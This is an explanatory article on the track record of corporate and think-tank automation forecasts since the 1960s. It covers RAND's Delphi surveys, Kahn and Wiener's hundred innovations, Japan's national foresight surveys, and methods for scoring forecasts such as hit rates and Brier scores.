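# The Track Record of Corporate Futurism and Automation Predictions Since the 1960s

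## Who made the forecasts and how they can be scored

Corporate futurism is the organised forecasting of long-term change by companies and the research bodies that work for them. It took shape in the United States after the Second World War, when military planners began to study the future systematically, and automation has been one of its main subjects ever since. From the early 1960s onwards, think tanks, corporate planners, consultants, computer scientists and popular authors predicted when machines would translate languages, run offices, drive cars and eventually think. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked against what happened.

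The results bear on how far to trust today's AI forecasts, and they are mixed. Some forecasters expected machines decades too early, while others expected far too little. In 1956, the year before Sputnik went into orbit, Britain's Astronomer Royal dismissed space travel as "utter bilge", according to a 1966 Time essay.

### The forecasters

The RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force created in 1946, supplied the early methods. Its analysts wrote scenarios, descriptions of possible futures used in planning. They also ran Delphi surveys, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used a Delphi survey to collect forecasts on automation and five other subjects from 82 respondents. Herman Kahn, RAND's most famous scenario writer, had left by then.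 According to Hudson Institute's *History & Values*, he founded the institute in 1961 with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen, and he wrote *The Year 2000* there with Anthony Wiener.

By 1966 forecasting was well funded. Time reported that General Electric kept 200 scientists, economists and engineers at a unit called Tempo, on a budget of more than $7 million a year, and that the Air Force was paying RAND $15 million a year. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired a Commission on the Year 2000, which brought RAND's methods into civilian use. According to *Predicting the Future of American Society*, Bell hoped that forecasting might serve as a planning mechanism in American society.

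Companies both bought forecasts and made their own. From the early 1960s, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) sold a Long Range Planning Service, charging $8,000 for its reports and access to its researchers. SRI's *Scenario planning* lists Royal Dutch Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the users of its approach. General Electric's planners drew heavily on Kahn and Wiener's book for their 1968 report on the company's future business environment. Futurists of those years often read and cited one another. When several of their reports agree on a date, the agreement is weak evidence for that date, because it may come from a shared source.

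In 1968 Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, who wrote the RAND survey, founded the Institute for the Future (IFTF) as a RAND spinoff with the engineer Paul Baran and support from the Ford Foundation. It later added a membership programme. A list of IFTF reports suggests what companies wanted to know. DuPont commissioned four volumes on changes in employee benefits, AT&T a study of the telephone industry from 1970 to 1985, and the insurer Skandia an estimate of the losses that computer systems might cause over fifteen years. A later report gave an outlook for industrial robots.

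Market analysts and consultancies sold narrower forecasts, usually of how many robots or how much software customers would buy by a given year. AI researchers made dated predictions in lectures and interviews, and later in surveys. Popular authors such as Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* was a bestseller in the 1970s, reached far more readers than any of these groups. The newest group is the forecasting platforms and tournaments of the 2010s and after, such as the Good Judgment Project and Metaculus. Their organisers ask for probabilities, set the rules for settling each question in advance and score every participant, a combination hardly anyone had used before for technology forecasts.

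Some early futurists would have objected to being scored. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were "mapping out possible futures", not predicting a single one. Helmer (1977) argued in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* that a forecast helps a planner if it separates avoidable uncertainty from genuine uncertainty, even if it is often inaccurate. Weather forecasters also distinguish accuracy from usefulness. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to their methods, defines accuracy as agreement with what happened and value as the help a forecast gives to someone making a decision. It would also be unfair to count a scenario as a failed prediction if its author never said it would happen. But Helmer defined a forecast as a probabilistic statement, and outsiders can check such a statement if it has a date.

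### Three kinds of forecast

A capability forecast is about when a machine will be able to do something, a deployment forecast is about when a technology will be in wide use, and an employment forecast is about how automation will change the number or kind of jobs. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel gave dates for all three kinds in a single list. The list included a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test (capability), the widespread use of robots as refuse collectors, household servants and sewer inspectors (deployment), and the automation of office work and services to the point of displacing 25% of the workforce (employment).

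A forecast can be right about one of the three and wrong about another. In 1966 some of the futurists in Time's essay held that shopping from home by video phone was "entirely feasible" but would fail because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. They were right about the capability. Their deployment forecast also looked right for a long time, since online sales were only about one percent of US retail trade in 2000, but by the mid-2020s the share was about a sixth. Recording only that futurists foresaw online shopping would leave out the deployment error and how long it took to become apparent.

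The same essay gave an estimate that only 10% of the population would be working by 2000, down from 40% when it was written. In 2000, nearly half of all Americans had jobs. Much automation had arrived in those 34 years, so a forecaster could have been right about many of the machines and still badly wrong about work. Whether a working machine becomes widely used depends on price, law, habit and competing products, and whether its wide use leads to lost jobs depends on how demand changes and what new work people find. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about jobs.

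### Turning a statement into a score

Resolving a forecast means judging, once its date has passed, whether it came true. The forecast must be worded so that two strangers would reach the same judgement. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Two people could disagree about how many services count as "many", or whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count as "high-IQ".

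Gordon and Helmer ran into the same trouble during their survey. One of their questions originally asked about machine intelligence in loose terms. They changed it to ask about a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test, and then added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English. Between the last two rounds, the median date moved from 1995 to 1990, and the range of the middle half of the answers shrank from 40 years to 16. The clearer wording may have helped, but respondents had also seen one another's answers by then, and Gordon and Helmer admitted they found no general pattern of success from rewording. They thought perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. They said in partial defense that precision often requires legalistic phrasing, which would have put respondents off.

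Making a forecast precise enough to check can also change what it predicts. A machine can pass an IQ test without having whatever quality made people ask about intelligence, so the checkable version of a forecast may come true while the interesting version remains unresolved. The scorer has to say which version the score refers to.

Forecasters are poor judges of their own forecasts. In its own history, for example, the Hudson Institute credits its 1987 study *Workforce 2000* with having "accurately forecasted" the changes in the American workforce, without listing those changes. It is better to have at least two judges who work from written criteria, do not know whose forecast they are reading, and publish how often they disagreed. This takes time, and Muehlhauser notes that relying on human judges to settle imprecise forecasts can be prohibitively expensive.

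Judges also need a rule for near misses, and they should set it before they see any results. One forecast from 1972, also on Muehlhauser's list, was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 370, and the concentration passed 380 around 2005. On a strict reading the forecast is false, but it missed by about five years, and its horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, was 28 years. Judges can keep to the strict reading, allow a stated margin, or record the size of the error without giving a verdict. Any of these will do if they apply it to every forecast, so that they aren't more generous to the forecasts they like.

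The simplest summary of a forecasting record is the hit rate, the share of resolved forecasts that came true. It depends on how vague forecasts are counted. Suppose that out of ten forecasts, four came true, three did not and three are too vague to judge. The hit rate is 57% if the vague forecasts are left out, 40% if they count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. A published hit rate is therefore of little use without the number of forecasts discarded.

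### Confidence and baselines

A hit rate also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser points out that if half of someone's forecasts come true, the verdict on that person should depend on whether they stated 90% confidence or 50%. A forecaster who stated 90% was badly overconfident, while one who stated 50% was well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened.

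Helmer claimed in 1977 that the early Delphi surveys were well calibrated. He wrote that a check at the Institute for the Future found that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability had occurred by the time of the check. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the paper he cited dates from 1970, six years after the RAND survey, and can cover only the early part of forecasts that ran to fifty years. The people checking also worked at an institute that two of the original forecasters had founded.

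Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, either. A person who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has perfect calibration and tells nobody anything. A single number that takes account of both calibration and boldness comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and the measure goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no questions the usual form of the Brier score is

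B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers, and some tournaments still report it that way.)

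Here are five invented forecasts about a warehouse robot, all with the same due date, from two invented forecasters.

| Forecast | Happened? | Probability from A | Squared gap for A | Probability from B | Squared gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can pick mixed goods from a bin | Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The robot can load a lorry unaided | Yes (1) | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
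| Half of large warehouses use the robot | No (0) | 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Warehouse jobs fall by a fifth | No (0) | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Warehouse jobs fall by half | No (0) | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.228** | | **0.363** |

If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", A and B gave the same five answers, and both have a hit rate of 60%. But their Brier scores differ widely. A did slightly better than someone who says 50% every time, and B did much worse because B was nearly certain of two things that did not happen. A's average also hides the gap between an excellent score of 0.05 on the two capability forecasts and a score of about 0.35 on the other three. Five forecasts are very few, especially when they are related. If warehouses do not buy the robot, the forecasts of lost jobs and wide use will probably both fail,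 so A may have made one mistake that was counted twice.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Stating a probability p gives an expected score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call any measure that rewards honest forecasts in this way a proper scoring rule.

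A forecaster's hit rate also depends on how hard the questions are. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6% for the first three months. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* explains that the case has become a classic of weather forecasting because it shows how little a hit rate means without a baseline, a simple method applied to the same questions for comparison.

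Technology forecasts can be compared with a simple benchmark, such as a base rate (how often events of that kind happen), a straight line through past data, or a poll of educated people taken at the same time as the expert forecast. Another option is to predict that little will change, which does very well on bold claims with short horizons. If every question has a fixed set of possible answers, random guessing can also be the benchmark. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert forecasting, used this method when he compared his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp". Ranking a forecaster of robot sales against a forecaster of thinking machines makes no sense without a benchmark, because one of them may just have had easier questions.

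### Seven obstacles in the old record

Muehlhauser set out to learn how accurate forecasts with horizons of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for systematic evaluations of past exercises, found only a few, and commissioned another from researchers who had already carried out a large one. The results disappointed him, for seven reasons:

1. Forecasters often worded their statements too loosely for anyone to judge.
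2. Even for a precise statement, the facts needed to check it may be hard to find.
3. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.
4. In most cases evaluators have no baseline with which to compare the forecasts.
5. The incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear.
6. Very few studies can show which factors made some forecasts better than others.
7. Old exercises may differ too much from the forecasting that people want to do now.

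Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be clearly true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Forecasts like the 1964 one of a "central data storage facility" with "wide access", due between 1971 and 1991, are harder to score. Something fitting that description has existed in every decade since the late 1960s, at first for thousands of users and eventually for billions, so whether the forecast was early, late or on time depends on how many users count as "wide access".

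Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score when reliable data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the evaluators found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Muehlhauser gives as an example of adequate precision a 1987 forecast that 52.0% of women aged 15 to 64 "in Germany" would have registered employment in 1990. Even that forecast is ambiguous, because East and West Germany united in October 1990, though the forecaster presumably meant West Germany.

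Muehlhauser reports that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies he had seen ever went back to check them, and many had no plan to. Few exercises gave rival forecasters or methods the same questions, so forecasters seldom had the incentive of a competitor to beat. Without controlled comparisons, it is also hard to say why one method did better than another. The people who chose a method may have been more careful, or luckier in their subject, and only randomly assigning forecasters to methods would separate these causes from the method's own effect with any confidence.

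Tetlock's research avoids most of these faults but runs into the last obstacle. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project mostly looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of expert political judgement included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year questions had come due by 2005, when he published the main results, and "long-term" in that book usually means three to five years. Many people cite the study as proof that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance within five years. Muehlhauser went back to the reported scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The questions were also unusually tidy, covering elections, growth rates and defence budgets, with prepared answers and plenty of past cases for estimating a base rate. Some of the forecasts Muehlhauser and his colleagues had to make were about events that had never happened.

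## Expert panels polled in rounds

RAND researchers developed the Delphi survey from the late 1940s onwards to get one usable answer from experts who disagree. The usual alternative was a committee. Norman Dalkey of RAND listed the drawbacks at a 1967 symposium, whose proceedings appeared as the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*. The member who talks most tends to decide the group's opinion but is no more likely than the others to know the subject. Much of the discussion is irrelevant, and members feel pressure to agree.

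In a Delphi survey, anonymous panellists exchange opinions without meeting. The organisers control what information goes back to the panellists and report the group's view as a statistic, usually the median, so nobody has to agree to a common position.

### From first questionnaire to final date

The organisers begin by choosing a panel. For the 1964 RAND survey, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and those who replied formed six panels, one for each subject. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

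In an open-ended first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second questionnaire, each panellist spread probabilities for every item over a series of future periods. The organisers used these to calculate the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of having happened.

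They then put the years in order. The median is the middle year. A quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper quartile, so half fall between the two. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

In the third round, panellists saw these results, and any who strongly disagreed with the majority were invited to say why. In the fourth, the panel read a summary of the dissenters' reasons and gave their final dates. The rounds were about two months apart.

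Answers could change considerably from one round to the next. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050 in the second questionnaire, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The last change came after panellists had read a minority argument that research had barely begun and the drugs would take at least fifty years. The organisers had also reworded the item between rounds, so the feedback may not account for all of the change.

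### Why answers converge

Opinions nearly always converge in a Delphi survey. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. It narrowed least for the automation panel, to 73%.

Dalkey gave three possible reasons why panellists' answers changed between rounds: social pressure, a second look at the problem, and new information from other panellists. Only the last clearly adds knowledge. In one RAND experiment, people answered 20 almanac-style factual questions, then revised their answers after seeing the group's results. A control group of 11 answered again without feedback. On nearly all the questions, the control group converged about as much as the others, and its second answers were about as accurate as theirs. Much of the benefit seems to have come from reconsidering the questions, which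 people can do without a panel.

Dalkey had some evidence in Delphi's favour. On questions with known answers, the median answer moved towards the truth more often than not. In a small experiment with ten graduate students, anonymous questionnaires did slightly better than structured discussion. But the second round of answers was more accurate than the fourth and last. Dalkey suggested that the students were tired, or had run out of relevant information and were letting their estimates wander.

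Almanac questions are also a poor guide to forecasts. Someone on the panel may half remember the length of a river, and feedback can spread that knowledge, but nobody knows the year in which robots will clean houses. Dalkey said that for long-range forecasts, the experimenters could report only that opinions converged.

The membership of the 1964 panels also kept changing. Only 15% of the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one. The panel returned 10 replies in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore have come from new people joining rather than from panelists changing their minds.

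### The automation forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer charted the automation panel's 25 forecasts as bars, in order of median date. Their text gives the exact year for five of them, including 1974 for tracking all aircraft automatically, 1979 for automatic decision-making by managers and 1990 for the machine with an IQ above 150. Any forecast charted between two of these five has a median date between their years. Six of the 25 turned out as follows.

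| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | US employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1979 | Wrong |
| Computers look up legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis search service opened in 1973 | Right |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Canadian weather bulletins from 1977; most ordinary text only from the late 2010s | About 40 years too early for general use |
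| Robots widely used as refuse collectors, household servants and sewer inspectors | 1979–90 | Robot vacuum cleaners became popular after 2002; general household robots are still not in wide use | Too early |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 | Machines able to read and answer such questions well arrived in the 2020s | More than 30 years too early |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Cruise control that adapts to the car ahead was on sale by the late 1990s; automated highways never got past trials | Partly right |

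The one clearly successful forecast was also the closest to existing work, since researchers in Pittsburgh were already searching statutes by computer in the early 1960s. A different selection of six forecasts would score somewhat better. For example, the panel also expected shops to check customers' credit through a direct link to the banks, with a median date between 1974 and 1979, and card companies did begin approving purchases electronically in the 1970s. The panel was good at predicting when computers would store and find records, but bad at predicting when machines would understand language or handle objects.

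A median is the date by which the panel thought the odds were even, so a late arrival is not always a serious error. Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists for the year by which they would be 90% confident, and that wait was typically 1.8 times as long. At that ratio, the wait for translation grows from at most 15 years to at most 27, which gives 1991 at the latest, and the date for the IQ machine becomes about 2011. Both dates were also too early.

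The IQ forecast shows how convergence can make a prediction worse. In the second-to-last round, the panel's range ended in 2025, which just about reaches the years when machines could do the task. In the final round, the range ended in 2000, so the panel had narrowed its forecast by discarding the answers closest to the truth.

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favorable. Bauman wrote that many of the 1964 predictions had come true and gave automated translators as an example, without mentioning that they were due in the 1970s. Almost any forecast of a possible technology will look good if it has unlimited time to come true. Bauman also listed some misses. For example, the population panel forecast 8 billion people for 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020.

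### What the panel expected for jobs

Gordon and Helmer also asked the automation panel about unemployment. Almost everyone thought automation would make it a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while most thought governments could prevent severe disruption with suitable measures.

The panellists proposed ten such measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. New types of employment, retraining and vocational training ranked near the top. Cutting the working week by 20% and lowering the retirement age by five years ranked further down, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last. The measures they considered desirable were mostly the ones they considered likely, so hope may have influenced their forecasts.

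Gordon and Helmer went further than most of the panel, writing that the automated economy might need only the ablest people to manage it and that most of the population might become "economically useless". One respondent disagreed completely and wrote that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment". This comment, quoted only in the appendix, was a much better guide to the next fifteen years than the majority's view, since US unemployment was 5.2% in 1964 and 5.8% in 1979.

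### Companies take up the method

Corporate planners liked Delphi because it was cheap and could cover any subject. One of the first large users was TRW, a maker of car parts, electronics and spacecraft, which called its exercises Probe. Harper North of TRW presented them at the 1967 symposium. The company's planners sorted future events under four headings (automotive, electronics, equipment and systems) and used forecasts to plan research. One of North's charts in the symposium proceedings showed a network of steps for developing holographic colour films, but holographic cinema never became a business.

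Dalkey told the same meeting that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision, and he hoped North might have examples.

IBM ran a larger exercise with GUIDE, an association of its customers, and reported it in full in 1971. Wylie's *Study of Advanced Applications* describes four questionnaires about future uses of computers. The panel, drawn from GUIDE's member companies and IBM, named 134 applications and studied 108 of them in detail, estimating when each would come into use and what the computers would need to be able to do. IBM kept the full report confidential, presumably because the estimates of what computers would need to do were useful to anyone designing them.

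Wylie's summary describes the world of 1985. More than one family in a hundred would have a home terminal for news, shopping, banking and lessons. Some people would work from home. In a fifth of metropolitan areas, shoppers would pay without cash or cheques. Factories would have robots that could sense and handle things as well as people can, and some plants would run with almost no human intervention.

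The forecast for home terminals was too low if every home computer is counted, since about 8% of American households had one by 1984. But most of those computers were not networked, and the panel had expected terminals connected by cable to central computers. The services arrived over the internet, from the 1990s on. The payments forecast was decades too early, and no robot of 1985 had anything like human senses or hands. Unattended production did exist in places, such as at the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, which was running machine tools overnight without workers by the early 1980s.

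Wylie warned that the results were not "the truth about the future" and pointed out that forecasts can help cause or prevent what they predict. But he was highly confident in the panel's dates and quantities because of the controlled exchange and repeated rounds. That is a mistake, because a procedure that makes people agree is not evidence that they are right.

Production engineers made the same mistake more expensively, if any company invested on the strength of their forecast. In the early 1970s their international research body, known as CIRP, ran a Delphi-type survey that reached good consensus on 94 events. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reprints the three that summed up its view of the automatic factory:

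- By 1980, software to automate and optimise every step in making a part would be in wide use.
- By 1985, a central computer would run and optimise complete factories.
- By 1990, more than half of new machine tools would belong to centrally controlled systems that moved parts between machines automatically.

None of these forecasts came true on time, and most machine tools built in 1990 were still stand-alone machines. Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, objects that the forecasters overestimated the technology and misjudged its direction. They expected one central computer to do everything, when small computers and programmable controllers were already taking over machine control. An engineer at a machine-tool company, who had some stake in the result, wrote the 1975 paper that reported the survey. The experts agreed about the automatic factory partly because they made the same assumptions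 about how computers would develop, and more rounds of polling would not have corrected those assumptions.

### Sackman's critique

By 1974 organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies, but almost nobody had asked in print whether the method worked. Sackman, a researcher at RAND, did so in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the Air Force. He examined about 150 studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people.

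He concluded that Delphi failed them. Organisers had no consistent way of defining an expert, and in many cases experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. The questions were vague and invited snap judgements on complicated matters. In his view, the consensus organisers reported was "manipulated group suggestion". Above all, they presented raw opinion as systematic prediction without checking it against independent facts. Sackman recommended that companies and government stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its principles experimentally.

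Gordon and Helmer had answered part of this ten years earlier. They conceded that the questions were vague and the expertise uneven, but argued that both faults are at least as bad when planners rely on expert judgement in the traditional way. Planners must rely on someone's intuition about events decades away, so even a modest improvement on casual guessing is useful. The experiments Dalkey described partly support this, since anonymous questionnaires did at least as well as discussion. When Helmer claimed in 1977 that the early forecasts were well calibrated, he was in effect also answering the charge that nobody had checked them.

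Sackman's case is also limited, because he did not compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods and said the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested, not proven. Delphi's defenders are right that a weak method may still beat the alternatives, which supports using it to collect opinions but gives planners no reason to trust a particular date. Sackman's demand for outside checks was the stronger point, and Japan has since gone furthest towards meeting it.

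### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese government has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. Each survey covers roughly the next thirty years. Thousands of experts answer two rounds of questions about hundreds of topics, such as a vaccine or a traffic control system. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over with the fifth survey. The twelfth had about 836 topics and covered the period to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents (2024).

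Prediction is only one aim of Japan's foresight surveys. Cuhls (2016) describes Japanese foresight as a way of shaping the future, with links to the government's science policy. This makes the surveys' accuracy harder to judge, since a predicted development may come true partly because the survey helped it get funding.

The organisers have gone back to check their topics, which very few forecasters do. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that in about 2009 twelve expert panels rated each topic from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. They rated about 70% as at least partially realised.

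The 70% figure includes "partially realised" topics, meaning those where only some of the content had come about and those that had come true from some points of view but not others. The judges also didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to establish, so a topic due in 1985 that arrived in 2005 counts the same as one that arrived on time.

Full realisation is much rarer. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the judgements made roughly twenty years after each survey. The table combines them with Yokoo's topic counts.

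| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The questions became harder over time, so the fall from 28% to 10% does not necessarily show a decline in skill. According to the Institute for Future Engineering, the share of topics that experts expected in the short term dropped from 24% in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about how technologies would spread through society. This depends on social conditions and is difficult to judge, so evaluators tended to choose "partially realised". In every survey, some topics had also not yet reached their predicted date after twenty years.

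The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the newest large reassessment, covers 1,596 topics from the sixth and seventh surveys, along with topics from the fifth that were still unrealised. The evaluators first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then questioned NISTEP's network of experts about the doubtful cases, and finally had specialists review the results. They again found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. This procedure is more careful than relying on a panel's judgement alone, but the result still depends heavily on what counts as partial realisation.

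### Why topics failed, and which came early

Technical difficulty was the most common reason forecasts failed in Japan, according to Yokoo, and accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. One unrealised topic in computing was the rapid development of large, error-free software, which experts in 1992 had expected by 2009. Cost was a frequent obstacle in energy, transport and construction. In communications, a rival technology often met the need first, as happened with a worldwide network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) forecast for 2004. Other topics, such as programming a computer by voice, forecast for 1996, failed because few people wanted them.

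Experts repeatedly pushed back some forecast dates. In 1971 they expected an integrated traffic control system for large cities by 1983. The next four surveys gave dates of 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003 for similar systems, and Yokoo still counts the idea as unrealised, apart from a partial success for the 1982 version. A second round of questions does not reliably correct such optimism. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that the median date changed between rounds for only about a fifth of topics, usually to two or three years later, while the range of answers narrowed for about half.

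The experts also predicted some developments too late. The judges found that 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for after the assessment date had already been realised, at least in part. In the fifth survey, 13 topics arrived more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. All 13 were only partially realised, and some of those judgments are doubtful. For example, the experts had forecast artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process for 2017, but the judges considered it partially realised by the end of 2009.

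In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which can hide the answers of the few respondents who foresee a breakthrough.

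## Think-tank lists and corporate scenarios

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) was one of the most famous forecasting books of its time. Daniel Bell's Commission on the Year 2000, a project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, wanted a set of likely developments as a starting point for discussing policy, and asked Kahn, a member, to supply it. He and Wiener compiled the book from five years of work at the Hudson Institute, without polling a panel. According to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, the institute's clients included the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense. That may be why at least seven of the book's hundred main technology forecasts concern weapons or war.

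### A hundred innovations by 2000

The two men explained their method in a shorter version of their work, published in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of *Daedalus*. They began with thirteen long-term trends they expected to continue, such as urbanisation and the growth of scientific knowledge. They then grouped events since 1900 into 33-year periods to see how each differed from the one before. Finally, they projected population, output and other quantities to 2000, assuming no great surprises, and varied this "surprise-free" future to make eight alternatives.

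Kahn and Wiener seem to have compiled the list of a hundred innovations more casually. They thanked four people for suggestions but described no procedure for choosing or checking the items. Human hibernation appears on the list twice, and one of the four, Robert Prehoda, published a book on suspended animation in 1969.

They wrote in Daedalus that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all 100 areas and that each was important enough to make a significant change by itself. They thought most people would see the first 25 as progress and the next 25 as controversial. They included the other 50 because they found them interesting and wanted to show how easy it was to produce a list of 100. That is a poor reason to include a forecast, and it may have lowered the standard for half the list.

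All the items were predicted to happen by the end of the century, and none was an employment forecast. The table shows how ten of the items on computers, robots and automation stood at the end of 2000.

| Forecast | Situation at the end of 2000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasive business use of computers | Normal in rich countries | Right |
| General use of automation in management and production | Common in factories and offices in rich countries | Right, but loosely worded |
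| Personal pagers, perhaps two-way pocket phones | More than 700 million mobile phone subscriptions worldwide | Right |
| Automatic real-time credit, audit and banking systems | Card payments and cash machines worked in real time, but audits did not | Mostly right |
| Shared computers that homes and businesses pay for by use | Businesses bought computer time this way in the 1970s, then mostly switched to their own machines | Partly right |
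| Home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world | About half of US households had a computer, but few used it to run the house | Half right |
| Computers as assistants in translation, teaching, diagnosis, design and other professional work | Routine in design, poor at translation, rare in diagnosis | Partly right |
| Extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans | About 750,000 industrial robots worldwide | Right for factories only |
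| Automated or more mechanised housekeeping | More dishwashers and microwave ovens, but no general household robots | Too vague to fail |
| Automated grocery and department stores | Barcode scanners, but staff still ran the shops | Wrong |

Kahn and Wiener also suggested that computers might serve, to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator. Chatbots have taken on that role since 2022, more than twenty years after the deadline. Their forecasts, like the RAND panel's, were most accurate about storing and sending information and least accurate about handling objects.

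The economist John Kay writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that the forecasts showed surprising foresight about information technology but missed miniaturisation and assumed terminals connected to a giant central computer, not personal computers. This is a little unfair, since the list includes home computers, but a central computer was the common expectation. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Daniel Bell predicted a national system with "tens of thousands of terminals" in homes and offices, a number that was too low by a factor of thousands.

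### Albright's audit

The fullest check of the list is Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
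4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

He averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were long hibernation, short hibernation, cheap and reasonably effective missile defence, and nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power.

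The cut-off is so strict that a forecast can fail even when seven out of eight expert judges think it came true. If seven rate it "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. The scale also mixes up whether something happened with how impressive it was to predict it.

Judges also had to decide for themselves what vague items meant. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for industrial purposes between 1965 and 1988, so the forecast about nuclear explosives was not simply false. The judges presumably took the forecast to mean routine use.

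The futurist Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low figure and scored the hundred forecasts himself. He judged that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25% were close. His scoring was not fully independent, because he had just reread Albright's. Counting the near misses raises his hit rate to 74%, similar to the 70% that Japanese judges reached by including partly realised topics.

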